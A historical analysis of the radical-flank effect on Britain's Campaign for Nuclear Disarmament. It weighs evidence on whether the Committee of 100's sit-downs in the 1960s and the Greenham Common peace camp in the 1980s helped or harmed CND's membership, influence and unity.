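On the eve of the December demonstrations, police arrested organisers of the Wethersfield protest under the Official Secrets Act, a law designed mainly for spies. Prosecutors charged six people with conspiracy and incitement. One of them, Pat Pottle, avoided arrest until the trial and addressed meetings in secret. When the trial opened in February 1962, the prosecution said the case was not political. The judge refused to let the defendants present their whole case. He sentenced the five men to 18 months and the one woman, Helen Allegranza, who asked him to treat her like the others, to 12.

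The sentences frightened people. Before the trial the Committee had already voted 32 to 12 against Arrowsmith's proposal for a second national demonstration at Wethersfield. After the trial 5,000 supporters held a lawful rally in Trafalgar Square, then queued outside police stations to offer themselves for arrest for the same offence. A month after the sentences, police arrested 1,172 people at a sit-down in Parliament Square, the last of the Committee's large sit-downs in central London.

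Some members concluded that sit-down protests were useless. In February 1963 eight of them circulated a paper called *Beyond Counting Arses*, which described the Committee's demonstrations as a "ritual pas-de-deux with the police". They wanted less co-operation with CND, links with other protest movements and the publication of state secrets. Ten days later four men broke into an underground bunker near Warren Row in Berkshire. It was a Regional Seat of Government, one of a network from which a small number of officials would run the country after a nuclear attack. Within two weeks three of the men went back with another member, Nicolas Walter, taking more film and drawing materials with them. On 10 April the group posted 3,000 copies of a pamphlet that revealed the bunker's location and purpose, signed "Spies for Peace". The courts never convicted anyone for it. Carroll (2010), in *Danger!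 Official Secret*, interviewed three of the four men who first broke in and one other member of the group.

They had timed the pamphlet for CND's Easter march, which passed within a few miles of the bunker. On the Saturday, some marchers left the route to demonstrate outside the bunker, although CND's marshals urged them not to. Skelhorn puts their number in the hundreds, and Bulkeley and colleagues put it in the thousands.

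CND's newspaper *Sanity* had printed some of the details. Southall and Atkinson, who had both helped to found youth branches of CND, recall in *CND 1958-65* that members of the executive feared prosecution and spent half the night tearing the page out of thousands of copies. Collins attacked the Spies on television on the Monday.

In a single episode, the militants drew enormous attention to the subject and turned CND's main public event into a story about somebody else's law-breaking. Bulkeley and colleagues believe that the publicity brought out a larger crowd for the last day. CND's own history lists the breakaway march among the things that caused division and cost the Committee support. Both accounts may be right, since the first concerns numbers and the second concerns unity.

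The disclosures may also have helped CND's argument against civil defence. Cohen (2019), in *Hearts and minds*, a doctoral thesis on propaganda about the British bomb, finds that CND succeeded in discrediting the official case for civil defence. The Spies supplied striking evidence for CND's argument, because the bunker had places for officials and none for the public. It is hard to say how much they contributed to CND's success, since CND had been making the argument for years.

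### Labour's votes of 1960 and 1961

CND suffered its heaviest blow when it lost the Labour Party's support, in the same year as the mass sit-downs. Judging whether the two events were related requires knowing how Labour made decisions. Each trade union cast all its votes at the annual conference as a single block, on instructions from its own conference or leaders. The largest union had as many votes as all the local parties combined.

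| Year | Unilateralist motion proposed by | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Two London local parties | 781,000 | 5,836,000 |
| 1958 | Fire Brigades Union | 890,000 | 5,611,000 |
| 1960 | Engineers | 3,303,000 | 2,896,000 |
| 1960 | Transport and General Workers | 3,282,000 | 3,239,000 |
| 1961 | Transport and General Workers | 1,891,000 | 4,309,000 |

Harris and colleagues argue that CND had little to do with the unilateralist victory of 1960. Local parties voted much as they had before. The change came from a few large unions, above all the Transport and General Workers, whose leader, Frank Cousins, was a unilateralist. Cousins had got the post in 1956 because his predecessor died within months of taking office. Hugh Gaitskell, Labour's leader, had weakened himself by losing the 1959 election and trying to remove the promise of public ownership from the party's constitution. Many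 delegates voted for unilateralism to damage Gaitskell. Greer, who had no sympathy with the left, also attributed the result mainly to Labour's disarray after the election.

If that is right, the reversal of 1961 is weak evidence that the Committee of 100 harmed CND, because CND had never had influence over the unions to lose.

The reversal has a well-documented cause of its own. Gaitskell told the Scarborough conference that he would "fight, fight and fight again", and made clear he would ignore its decision. Within two weeks his supporters had formed the Campaign for Democratic Socialism to overturn it, and by February 1961 they claimed 2,000 offers of help. That month Richard Crossman, a Labour MP, and Walter Padley, the shopworkers' leader, published a compromise under which Britain would give up its own bomb but stay in NATO. Several unilateralists accepted it, including Michael Foot,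 one of CND's founders. The shopworkers and engineers changed sides in the spring, and the foundry workers and vehicle builders had done the same by June. In all, eleven unions with 1,551,000 votes switched.

Votes for Cousins's motion fell by 1,391,000 between the two conferences, so those eleven unions are enough to account for the whole loss.

The dates also make it less likely that the sit-downs caused the reversal. The Committee's most provocative action, on 17 September, came months after the unions had shifted, and by 22 July the Economist was confidently predicting victory for Gaitskell. Only two sit-downs came early enough to matter, and one of those ended without an arrest. The other, on 29 April, fell in the middle of the union conference season, so it could have swayed some delegates. But both Harris et al. and Bulkeley et al. explain the reversal without it. These two left-wing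 accounts appeared in the same journal and share phrases, so they are not independent. Greer disliked the Committee and would have had every reason to blame it, but instead credits Gaitskell's campaign and a general fear of giving Cousins power.

Bulkeley and colleagues think the influence ran the other way, and that people joined the sit-downs because they could see that the campaign was losing the support it had won in the Labour Party. By late summer, they argue, the certainty of defeat there was bringing the Committee new supporters.

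The Committee also did a subtler kind of harm, because people who were planning sit-downs were not attending union branch meetings. Harris and colleagues remark that campaigners might have been expected to spend 1961 defending what they had won in the unions, but that it became "the year of the Committee of 100" instead. Yet both left-wing accounts blame CND's leaders more, for issuing a bulletin that treated a conference vote as if it had won over the party and for avoiding the question of NATO. CND's conference had declared against NATO membership in 1960, Cousins would not commit himself, and the compromise took advantage of this difference.

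After 1961 the militants embarrassed CND within the Labour Party. In May 1962 hecklers wearing CND badges shouted down Gaitskell in Glasgow. Greer says they were Communists, while Skelhorn identifies Scottish supporters of the Committee among them. Glasgow CND would not disown them. Greer thinks the incident was harmful but concedes that by then Labour's unilateralists had little left to lose.

Politicians did not shut CND out either. Cohen records that in 1962 the Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed to meet a group of CND women to persuade them of the case for the bomb. Cohen describes this as an attempt to manage criticism when many women feared the effects of fallout on children, and does not connect it with the sit-downs, although it is also what one would expect if officials preferred to deal with respectable protesters. Shaw (2025), in *The campaign and the new movements, 1964–79*,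 points out that Labour's 1964 manifesto attacked the Polaris missile in terms that CND used. Harold Wilson won the election and kept Polaris, with four submarines instead of the planned five.

### Marches, groups and income

CND's organisation was largest in the spring of 1960, before the Committee of 100 existed, when it had 500 adult groups, 100 college groups, 160 youth groups and seven full-time regional staff. The crowds at the end of the Easter march peaked later.

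| Easter | Estimated crowd | Main events since the previous Easter |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 30,000 to 100,000 | Sit-down and lawful march at Harrington |
| 1961 | 100,000 to 150,000 | Scarborough vote; first Committee sit-down |
| 1962 | 150,000 | Mass arrests; Labour's reversal; Wethersfield trial |
| 1963 | 80,000 | Cuban missile crisis; cancelled sit-down |
| 1964 | 10,000 to 20,000 | Test ban treaty |

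Bulkeley and colleagues use these marches to attack what they call the "liberal myth" that civil disobedience killed CND. The biggest crowds came in 1961 and 1962, when the sit-downs were at their height. This is evidence against any claim that law-breaking quickly drove supporters away. It is weaker evidence that law-breaking helped, because the crowds had been growing by tens of thousands a year and stopped growing between 1961 and 1962. New recruits may have replaced people who left. Harris and colleagues, who noticed the slowdown at the time, also doubted that attendance measured much, since a walk at Easter required little of anybody. The marchers already supported the cause, so their numbers don't show how the Labour voters whom Collins feared to offend reacted.

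There are small, direct signs that the militants helped the moderates. After the Easter march of 1961, a few dozen members of the Direct Action Committee set out on a seven-week walk to Holy Loch, and several new CND groups formed along their route, according to Skelhorn. An activist's account of the walk is better evidence than a national total because it shows that recruitment happened where and when the militants visited.

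The same weekend also provides evidence of harm. CND had worked for a year on the march. At its end, Ralph Schoenman led 500 people away to the American embassy, where police arrested him and others. Police arrested another 25 marchers who sat down outside a police station to demand their release. Bulkeley and colleagues report that the next day's newspapers gave all the publicity to the sit-down, although it involved a tiny fraction of a crowd that may have reached 150,000.

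CND's finances declined more clearly. Its budget was £30,000 a year in 1961, but by 1963 it was having trouble raising £1,000 a month, or £12,000 a year. Without accounts that show who stopped giving and when, nobody can tell whether donors disliked the Committee, gave to it instead, or lost interest in the bomb.

There is better evidence on whether the Committee drew people away from CND. In *'Fill the jails'*, a thesis based on interviews with 24 former Committee members, Carroll (2011) found that some belonged to both organisations but that many came from left-wing, progressive or anarchist backgrounds. They wanted to challenge the authorities actively and thought petitioning inadequate. These motives differ from those that earlier writers had attributed to CND supporters. Such people might never have done routine work for CND, in which case the Committee added more people to the movement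 than it took from CND. However, the sample is small and consists of people willing to recall their part more than forty years later. People who joined the Committee briefly and then returned to CND would have been less likely to be included.

The sociologist Frank Parkin also surveyed supporters of CND, the lawful wing, in the 1960s, and Richard Taylor and Colin Pritchard later surveyed 400 CND members for *The Protest Makers*. According to Ross's *Over Twenty Years of the CND in Britain* (1985), Taylor and Pritchard used the answers to analyse the groups within the movement, their ideologies and what their members were doing twenty years on. The surveys can show how activists regarded law-breaking, but not how many outsiders would have joined without it.

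### Cuba and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and the test ban treaty of August 1963 are the main rival explanations for CND's decline. Their timing helps separate their effects from the Committee's.

The Committee weakened before CND did. Its turnout at Holy Loch in June 1962 was half what it expected, and it cancelled the Air Ministry sit-down that September. Both events came before the Cuban missile crisis and the test ban treaty, so neither can explain the Committee's decline. Prison sentences, impossible targets and routine are more plausible explanations. Attendance at CND's Easter march held steady in April 1962, seven months after the Committee's largest demonstration. It fell by nearly half in April 1963, six months after the crisis, and collapsed in March 1964, after the treaty. If the Committee had driven away CND's supporters, one would expect the drop to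 begin in 1962.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 hurt both organisations in ways that had nothing to do with tactics. Thousands demonstrated and found that they could not influence events. The crisis then ended without war, which was a blow to campaigners who had spent five years predicting nuclear destruction. In November CND's leaders published *Steps Towards Peace*, a plan that began with keeping all nuclear weapons within the territories of the two superpowers. Many members took this for a retreat from unilateralism, and a row over policy followed.

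The Committee added somewhat to the damage. Pat Arrowsmith and another leading activist, Wendy Butlin, flew to the west of Ireland during the Cuban missile crisis because they believed war was imminent, and the press mocked them. But CND's officials told Greer in 1963 that they thought they had gained support because of the crisis. They had an interest in saying so, and the march that Easter suggests they were wrong.

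The Test Ban Treaty took away an issue on which CND had broad sympathy. Cohen credits the movement with helping to push ministers towards a genuine commitment to stop atmospheric tests, and ends his study in 1963 because CND's influence tapered off after that. At the 1964 election, the Conservatives used the treaty against CND with a poster that showed a lolling protester with a CND sign above the words "meanwhile the Conservatives have signed the Test Ban Treaty". They were using the image of a layabout to discredit the lawful organisation. Shaw says that the poster had little success because defence was not prominent in the campaign.

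CND was also losing Labour MPs, as its critics on the left noticed. They disappeared from its executive between 1962 and 1964, and in 1963 Foot, Judith Hart and Anthony Greenwood withdrew from its National Council. Southall and Atkinson attribute this to Harold Wilson, who replaced Gaitskell as leader in early 1963 and persuaded the left that his policies would be different. MPs who expected to be ministers had a reason to leave a protest movement regardless of what the Committee of 100 was doing.

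### Reputation, unity and policing

Critics inside and outside the movement agreed that the public disliked the nuclear disarmers. At the end of 1961 a leading Committee member told colleagues that they had become "a group isolated from the general body of public opinion and feeling". Greer wrote that the public saw the disarmers as a sincere but misguided rabble led by eccentric celebrities. He attributed this to the direct actions, press reporting of the Aldermaston march, and Communist attempts to get into the movement. Only the first concerns law-breaking. Cohen shows that the mass-circulation newspapers largely supported the bomb, so CND could have expected a poor press even without the law-breaking.

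Bulkeley and colleagues say that the public saw CND "quite simply as synonymous with the sit down", which they take as a sign of how well civil disobedience advertised the cause. They cite no survey for this claim. If it is true, assimilation should have outweighed contrast, because few people could tell the two groups apart. Polls found about 30% support for unilateralism in 1960 and 21% in spring 1962. These figures fit a loss of support but do not identify its cause, and the questions may have differed.

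The evidence of harm to unity is much firmer, because the people involved left written reasons. Russell and Collins fell out over the Committee's creation. Breakaway marchers scuffled with police at the end of the 1962 Easter march. That July, Arrowsmith and the clergyman Michael Scott resigned from CND's National Council because Collins would not carry out a conference decision in favour of strikes against the bomb. When Collins left in 1964, he demanded "a complete repudiation of neo-Tolstoian anarchy within CND". However, the rows over NATO and *Steps Towards Peace* would have happened without any sit-downs, and the March 1959 conference had split over civil disobedience before the Committee existed.

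Some of this ill feeling grew as the Committee's membership changed. Russell and the actress Vanessa Redgrave resigned in January 1963. Carroll quotes Taylor's finding that the Committee's beliefs had by then "shifted decisively to the left" and that the celebrities had withdrawn or lost their influence. The political scientist Frank Myers argued in 1971 that the Committee suffered because younger, less manageable people had taken over from experienced leaders. Carroll is not sure that the new membership caused the Committee's decline, but it did make co-operation with CND harder, because the founders had differed from CND in method, while some of their successors regarded CND as part of the problem.

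There is one clear case of policing restrictions that fell on everybody. In July 1963 the Committee planned protests against a state visit by the Greek royal family. The Home Secretary declared that he would "clear the streets of the self-styled Committee of 100", and the Ministry of Works briefly banned all demonstrations in London, including lawful ones. CND marched to Hyde Park in solidarity with Greek peace campaigners. Because the Home Secretary named the militants as his reason, it is credible that their plans led to restrictions on the moderates too.

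Some official hostility to CND had other causes. In 1962 a court martial sentenced an air force radio operator to 84 days' detention after he refused to leave CND, and the next year two more airmen went to prison over a letter to Peace News proposing a CND branch in the armed services. Commanders would probably have punished the men even without the civilian sit-downs in Whitehall. CND kept holding its Easter marches through the years of mass arrests.

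### Judgements of participants and historians

Collins blamed the Committee most directly. "Not all publicity is publicity for good," he said when he resigned. His account is strong evidence of the quarrels within the movement, but he offered no evidence of the Committee's effect on the public. He had also held his view of civil disobedience since 1958, before there were any results to judge.

Peggy Duff, who ran CND's office throughout, had as much reason as Collins to defend it. But in her 1971 memoir, which Rai quotes, she directed her criticism mainly at CND itself. She thought too many of its leaders were paternalists who lacked the courage to lead the movement as it was. Its members wanted "to remain respectable within the establishment and to challenge it too", and she believed this contradiction destroyed CND. She saw the Committee as a symptom of these problems, because people who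 wanted to challenge the establishment would have found some outlet and CND's leaders offered them none. She also criticized the sitters, because so many of them paid their fines, went home and left the thinking to their leaders.

The Committee's supporters also had mixed views of it. Harris and colleagues, including Noel Tracy, who was active in the Committee, called its readiness to break the law "fertile and necessary" for a mass movement, but criticised its martyr's complex and "isolated emotionalism". Rai, looking back from the present, thinks both wings wrongly treated the bomb as a mistaken policy that protest could separate from the rest of the state, as Collins's earlier campaign had limited hanging. Rai sees the bomb as near the centre of British power.

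The fullest history is Richard Taylor's *Against the Bomb* (1988). It draws on the archives of the four main organisations and on interviews with leading figures, according to the University of Bradford's *Papers of Richard Taylor*. *CND First Time Around* (Anderson, 1988), a review in the left-wing weekly Tribune, quotes its conclusions. Taylor found every strategy inadequate. The direct actionists had "neither ultimate political coherence nor sufficient human and material resources" for their aims, the moralists in CND avoided political questions, and the far left was too weak to lead. His sympathies lay with the New Left, socialists who had broken with both Communism and Labour orthodoxy, so he had no stake in defending either Collins or the Committee.

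Taylor thought the movement's lasting effect was a "culture of protest" that grew from the late 1960s, in which nonviolent direct action became almost commonplace. If he is right, the Committee lost its own campaign but made its methods easier for later moderates to accept. By 1988, Anderson noted, CND had room for "the wire-cutters as well as the lobbyists", and nothing like the 1960s split had happened again.

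## The Greenham Common women's peace camp and CND in the 1980s

### From march to camp

In June 1980 the British government announced that American cruise missiles would go to two air bases, Greenham Common in Berkshire and Molesworth in Cambridgeshire. Anti-nuclear protesters already knew Greenham. For *I was arrested at Greenham in 1962*, Carroll interviewed six women who had belonged to the Committee of 100. She sees that group's methods and lack of hierarchy as forerunners of the later camp.

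The camp began with a lawful march. Ann Pettitt, who lived on a small farm in West Wales, organised it with three other women in the summer of 1981. They called themselves Women for Life on Earth and wanted a televised debate about the missiles with John Nott, the Defence Secretary. McDonald (2017), in *Widening the web*, a master's thesis that draws on the archives of CND and the campers, reports that CND's executive took little interest but, after repeated requests, sent £250 for leaflets and advertising. The organisers did not want to exclude men, because they feared that a women-only march would associate them with a kind of feminism they thought hostile to men, and because they needed CND supporters to put the marchers up overnight.

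About fifty people left Cardiff on 27 August to walk the 180 kilometres to Greenham. The organisers worried that the press was losing interest, so the day before the march arrived, four women chained themselves to the base's fence, as suffragettes had done. The marchers thought this went so well that they decided to stay. The camp therefore turned to law-breaking for the reason Russell had given twenty years earlier, that lawful protest no longer made news.

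In February 1982 the women at the camp decided to make the camp and its protests women-only. One of them, Sarah Green, recalled that everyone at the meeting agreed and nobody thought about the practicalities. Pettitt, who was not there, said the remaining men had outstayed their welcome, attracted other young men from the town and avoided the housework. Morrison (1986), who visited the camp, adds in the political science thesis *Cycles of Protest in the Post-War British Peace Movement* that the women were worried about their security at night and wanted to make decisions without a hierarchy or men taking over. Men could still visit by day. None of these reasons involved CND, but the rule caused most of the later trouble between CND and the camp.

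The camp's politics changed as new women arrived. The sociologist Sasha Roseneil studied 35 campers and found that 10% of those who joined in 1981 were lesbians, compared with 42% in 1982 and 67% in 1983. Each year's group was very small, so the percentages are rough, but other accounts describe the same change. By the mid-1980s, women at different gates were also campaigning about uranium mining in Namibia, violence against women and animal liberation. People who disliked the camp by then could have been objecting to its feminism or way of life as easily as to its law-breaking.

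### Blockades, silos and courts

The camp became famous through a few weeks of protests in the winter of 1982 to 1983. On 12 December about 30,000 women surrounded the base, joining hands and hanging decorations on the nine-mile fence. They had heard about it through chain letters and "telephone trees", according to The Week's *The women of Greenham Common and their legacy 40 years on*. The next day 2,000 women blockaded the entrances. On New Year's Day, 44 women climbed the fence and danced on the missile silos for an hour before guards noticed them and police arrested them.

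Morrison and McDonald both give a figure of 30,000 without saying who counted. Nine miles is about 14,500 metres, and a person holding hands with two neighbours covers perhaps a metre and a half, so just under 10,000 people could have closed the circle. A complete chain is therefore consistent with a crowd of 30,000 but does not confirm it. Estimates of other crowds varied widely. CND claimed 250,000 people for its Hyde Park rally of June 1982, and the police said 125,000.

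Few women lived at the camp permanently, and the number of residents varied from a handful to well over a thousand. The women set up smaller camps at the other gates, and by 31 December 1983 they were living outside all of them. McDonald dates the authorities' first attempt to clear the site to the winter of 1981, while Morrison dates the first evictions to May 1982. After that, evictions and imprisonment became routine. Courts often told the women to promise to keep the peace, and jailed those who refused. Woodcraft, in *Women's Peace Camp at Greenham Common*, describes how the women used their court appearances as part of the campaign.

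In 1984 a group of Greenham women, joined by two members of the American Congress, sued the Reagan administration in New York, arguing that the missiles at Greenham increased the risk of nuclear war and broke international law. The court dismissed the case as a political question that judges could not decide. The women had expected to use the court documents on an American speaking tour whatever the result.

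The first missiles arrived in November 1983. The women at the camp then spent much of their time watching for the convoys that took the launchers into the countryside for exercises.

### CND takes up direct action

CND had opposed civil disobedience in 1961, but in November 1982 its conference in Sheffield voted to use nonviolent direct action against Trident, the submarine missile that Britain was buying to replace Polaris. Morrison places the Greenham women's action on the silos before this vote, but by her own dates it came six weeks afterwards. But the women had chained themselves to the fence in 1981, so they had broken the law well before CND adopted the policy.

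A CND survey found that 74% of members approved of nonviolent direct action and 33% said they would not take part, so at least 7% approved but would not take part themselves. It is unclear how CND chose its respondents. The figures would be more reliable if they came from the stratified random sample described in the UK Data Service's *Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament National Membership Survey, 1982*. That survey covered members' backgrounds, some of their attitudes and their views on CND's future.

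Memories of the 1960s may have made CND's leaders more willing to accept new methods. McDonald describes an executive that studied its past mistakes, held planning meetings and commissioned market research, hoping to attract people beyond Labour and the unions. Unlike Russell, no CND leader left to found a rival organisation. The chairwoman, Joan Ruddock, visited the camp in November 1981, and the general secretary, Bruce Kent, praised it at that year's conference.

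CND later organised its own versions of the camp's activities. In March 1984 it set up Cruisewatch, a network of men and women who followed the missile convoys and broadcast their positions. Michael Heseltine, who had replaced Nott as Defence Secretary, had said that the convoys would "melt into the countryside". Cruisewatch tracked every convoy that left Greenham in the six years it operated. It relied on the women at the gates to report when a convoy was leaving, and many of them resented the attention Cruisewatch received. One camper, Beth Junor, wrote in her memoir that the peace movement's leaders treated the women as "tokens to be cashed in when needed".

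In autumn 1984 CND began asking supporters to pledge to take action at Molesworth, where builders had not yet started on the missile silos. A small Christian camp of men and women was already there. CND's pamphlet described Molesworth as a possible "second Greenham", but one open to everyone. At the Easter protest in 1985, Kent tried to cut through the perimeter fence in full view of the police.

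By then CND's best-known figure was also breaking the law, so lawbreaking alone no longer made the Greenham camp a radical flank. The camp was still more radical than CND in its feminism, its exclusion of men and its members' readiness to go to prison repeatedly. Morrison thought that by the mid-1980s CND's activities had become so unremarkable that it could hardly attract the press.

### The dispute over women-only protest

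In 1983 CND's leaders complained that the activists breaking the law would not let them in, although in 1961 the leadership had tried to keep such activists at a distance.

CND held its main Easter protest of 1983 partly at Greenham. About 70,000 men and women formed a 22-kilometre chain from the base, past the weapons establishment at Aldermaston, to an ordnance factory at Burghfield. A CND memorandum had predicted "some controversy", but the reaction was much stronger. Over the following months, some marchers wrote to criticise CND for condoning the women's protest, while others accused it of sabotaging that protest.

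Ruddock tried to satisfy both sides in an interview with the magazine *Woman's World* that July, though neither group of letter-writers would have been happy with her answer. She praised the women's sincerity and courage but included them among the movement's "more extreme wings", and she complained that the press ignored the thousands who worked for disarmament in more orthodox ways.

CND's magazine *Sanity* printed three articles on the question that spring. One, by Annie Tunnicliffe, regretted the exclusion of men and said there was more sisterhood in a bus queue than in the women's peace movement. The editors said nine out of ten letters agreed with her. The letters are evidence only of the views of readers who wrote to the magazine, and McDonald notes that the debate included no views from the Greenham women.

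In another article, Sue Spiller worried that the public would see Greenham as a separate campaign from CND's and conclude that the movement had split. If she was right about the public, CND had less to fear from being associated with Greenham than its leaders thought. Spiller wanted a united movement, but a visible separation might have protected CND's reputation better.

Relations worsened during 1983. Jane Freer, a camper, burned 5,000 copies of a Greenham newsletter because she disliked the way CND had edited it. In October Kent visited the camp to suggest holding a torchlit vigil for men and women there on 10 December, and the women refused. A CND committee wrote on 22 November of "painful disputes" that had led to an "impasse". The annual conference settled the matter in the camp's favour in December by voting to support the women's independent actions.

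Rape allegations at the mixed peace camp at Molesworth reopened the dispute. In autumn 1985 a woman there said that a man had raped her, and other women made similar accusations the next year. The police heard of only one allegation, and nobody was charged. Meg Beresford, who had succeeded Kent as CND's general secretary, condemned violence but wrote that peace camps ran their own affairs. In March 1987, 22 women occupied the office of *Sanity*, CND's magazine, and demanded coverage, and it published a long article on the rapes and CND's failings. Many women thought the affair justified the women-only rule that Greenham had adopted in 1982.

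CND's leaders spent a good deal of time on disputes with the camp, and the friction is easy to document. But the two wings quarrelled over who could protest at the base and who spoke for women, and hardly at all over breaking the law. A militant group that admitted men would have avoided most of the argument. The damage to CND was also smaller than in the 1960s, when Russell resigned as its president and led a rival national organisation. Nothing comparable happened over Greenham. The camp did more harm to itself when it split in 1987 over accusations of racism and many long-standing residents left.

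The camp also had critics in the women's movement. In April 1983 a group of radical feminists held a workshop in London and published a pamphlet, *Breaching the Peace*, in which they argued that Greenham was diverting women from feminism into a traditional appeal on behalf of children. They feared that the newer peace camp, which they thought insufficiently feminist, would take their energy and blur their message, as moderates usually fear a radical flank will do.

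### CND's membership

The best evidence that the camp helped CND would be that it made CND's membership grow faster. Membership figures vary slightly between accounts. The Independent gives around 4,500 members in 1980 and more than 100,000 in 1984. Lewis (1997), an opponent of CND who commissioned polls against it in the 1980s, gives a peak of 110,000. The table combines these figures with others from the two theses and one from another Independent article, which dates the total of 110,000 to 1985.

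| Year | National members | Source | Greenham and cruise | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 4,287 | McDonald | NATO decides on the missiles in December | Soviet troops enter Afghanistan |
| 1980 | 3,500 to 4,500 | Morrison; The Independent | Government names the two bases | Civil defence pamphlet; Trident order; Reagan's election |
| 1981 | 15,000 new members | McDonald | March from Cardiff; camp begins | 250,000 demonstrate in London |
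| 1982 | About 50,000 | McDonald | Camp excludes men; 30,000 encircle the base | Civil defence exercise collapses |
| 1983 | 70,000 by May | Morrison | Women dance on the silos; missiles arrive in November | Conservatives win the June election |
| 1984 | 100,000 to 110,000 | McDonald; Morrison; Lewis | Women track convoys | CND sets up Cruisewatch |
| 1985 | 92,000 or 110,000 | McDonald; The Independent | Camp continues | CND concentrates on Molesworth |

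CND had grown about tenfold before most people had heard of the camp. The women had been at Greenham for seven weeks when a quarter of a million people marched in London in October 1981. CND's membership rose by roughly 23,000 a year between 1980 and 1982 and roughly 25,000 a year between 1982 and 1984, so the annual figures show no jump once the camp became famous.

This does not rule out an effect. The people keenest to join an organisation tend to join early, so growth normally slows unless something brings in a new kind of recruit. That may have happened in early 1983. If the 1982 total dates from the end of that year, CND gained 20,000 members in about five months, or 4,000 a month, twice its average. Those months began with the encirclement and the silo dance, but they also included CND's Easter chain, a government publicity campaign on defence and the approach of a general election,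 any of which could have brought people in.

The new recruits may well have been women. Morrison says that Quakers formed the largest single bloc in the first wave of protest and that women's groups predominated in the second. CND had its own reasons for wanting more women, and by early 1982, before the encirclement, its market researchers had recommended appealing to them. The camp probably made it easier for women to picture themselves as protesters. But without a record of who joined when and why, it is impossible to say how many joined because of Greenham.

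Many other events explain the general increase. CND's membership had already risen by 30% between 1978 and 1979, mostly before NATO's decision. The Soviet Union had stationed its own new missiles, the SS-20s, in range of Western Europe, and the United States Senate had not ratified the second arms limitation treaty. In March 1980 the government published *Protect and Survive*, a pamphlet on how households should prepare for nuclear war. The advice was so plainly inadequate that it alarmed people. The historian E. P. Thompson answered it within weeks with *Protest and Survive*. Labour-controlled councils declared themselves nuclear-free zones, and in 1982 their refusal to co-operate wrecked a national civil defence exercise called Hard Rock. Large movements also grew in West Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, which had no equivalent of Greenham. Fear of the missiles probably drew people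 to both CND and the camp, and the camp probably added to CND's numbers by an amount nobody can now determine.

Morrison argues that the militants made CND smaller. In her view, people weigh the benefits of belonging to a movement, such as friendships and newsletters, against the burdens, and direct action added to the burdens. She writes that CND's vote on direct action in November 1982 alienated many members who could not face arrest. She does not measure this effect, and CND's membership roughly doubled in the two years after the vote. Nobody had to take part, so members could also support the policy without risk. Her argument fits the decline after 1984 better, but by then the missiles had arrived and the Conservatives had won a large majority, which would have discouraged members whatever tactics CND had chosen.

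CND's income grew along with its membership. The New York Times reported in May 1983 that it had risen from $40,000 in 1980 to $750,000 in 1983, and by 1984 CND's turnover was well over a million pounds. The camp appears to have drawn little of this money away from CND. Its residents asked readers of the feminist magazine *Spare Rib* for blankets, transport and food, which few people would otherwise have sent to CND.

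The camp must have drawn some women who would otherwise have worked for CND, but a serious loss of volunteers is unlikely because CND had over 1,000 local groups and forty paid staff in 1984.

### Newspapers and ministers

The press was fairly kind to the camp at first. After the encirclement, the Daily Mail described the protest as "moving but misguided". Morrison writes that coverage became steadily less favourable from 1983, particularly towards the Greenham women. According to McDonald's summary of *Femininity in Dissent*, the criminologist Alison Young found that the tabloids presented the women as dirty, diseased and sexually abnormal, in contrast with a clean and healthy society.

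The newspapers also made use of former campers. In July 1986 the Sun published an interview with Ann Pettitt and another early camper, Fran De'Ath, under a headline blaming "loony lefties" for letting the missiles in. It quoted Pettitt as saying that sitting in the mud on a main road was futile. Pettitt had published some of her reservations about the camp herself, but she wrote to CND's general secretary that she was disgusted by how the paper had portrayed her.

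The government began its own campaign at about the same time. According to CND, official files show that ministers feared losing the argument over cruise missiles. Nott thought the government had underestimated the opposition to the weapons at Greenham, and warned, "We may find that public opinion runs away from us." In 1983 Heseltine took charge of Defence Secretariat 19, a Ministry of Defence unit that promoted NATO and tried to discredit CND. Some of its material reached the public through sympathetic pressure groups. Before the June election Heseltine also sent Conservatives in marginal seats advice on answering CND, with information about the alleged left-wing connections of its leading members.

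Heseltine's main charge against CND was that left-wingers ran it. He could have made the same charge if nobody had camped at Greenham, which matters for judging whether the camp harmed CND. The clearest case of opponents organising against the women was Women and Families for Defence, which Lady Olga Maitland founded in March 1983 to counter the women's peace groups. Local people opposed the camp as well. *Yr Ymgyrch yn Parhau!*, a thesis on the camp's Welsh connections, lists a group called Ratepayers Against Greenham Encampment.

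In the election the Conservatives concentrated on Labour's confusion over Polaris. Labour's manifesto was vague about whether a Labour government would scrap the system, and the senior Labour figures James Callaghan and Denis Healey said during the campaign that Britain should not give it up without Soviet concessions. CND had concentrated on cruise and Trident, where it had more public sympathy. Labour lost badly, but its divisions over Polaris and other policies explain the defeat more directly than the Greenham women do.

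Young studied what the newspapers printed, and her work does not show what readers came to think of CND as a result. The histories by Morrison and McDonald do not measure this either. CND's own market research came closest to measuring it.

### Attention and dislike

People who think the camp helped CND can point to its fame. In a poll published in 1984, only 6% of the British public had not heard of it. James Hinton, a veteran anti-nuclear campaigner, called the encirclement "the most effective single action undertaken by the peace movement in the 1980s". Beresford told CND's executive in July 1984 that, according to British research, the camp had done more than any other activity to awaken public concern about cruise missiles. The passage McDonald quotes does not identify the research, and Beresford wanted CND to learn from the women. But she was well placed to judge, and she was admitting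 that another group had outdone her own.

The militants' fame helps a moderate organisation only if it makes people think better of the cause, or at least think more about it. In October 1984 a market research firm reported to CND on group discussions with people who sympathised with the campaign and people who did not. The sympathisers deplored the way the press had misrepresented the Greenham women, but the others showed "a very strong prejudice" against the women.

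This is the best evidence that the camp alienated voters, but it has a serious weakness. The researchers grouped people by their opinion of CND before describing their opinion of Greenham, so the result cannot show which opinion came first. People who opposed disarmament may have disliked the women because of their cause. The study also relied on small discussion groups, which reveal what kinds of opinion exist but are a poor guide to how common each one is.

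McDonald concludes from the public response in 1984 that few people would distinguish between CND and Greenham. If so, assimilation probably outweighed contrast, and each hostile story about the camp would have damaged CND a little. Yet neither the market research nor the angry letters he cites show that people confused the two organisations. A CND member who wrote to *Sanity* in April 1984 that the women had become "our biggest liability" feared that the public would confuse them. Polls that Lewis commissioned found that support for unilateral disarmament hardly changed in these years, which is evidence against a large effect in either direction.

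The camp's effect as a moral example is clearer, at least among people who already sympathised. Women in Sicily and New York State set up camps modelled on Greenham. Betty Cook, a miner's wife who had protested there, told *Sanity* that the women had inspired her and that she hoped miners and anti-nuclear campaigners would work together. CND's leaders also changed. From 1984 *Sanity* linked the arms race to health cuts, poverty abroad and uranium mining, much as the women did. Beresford became general secretary in 1985 after praising the Greenham women's "sheer bloody mindedness".

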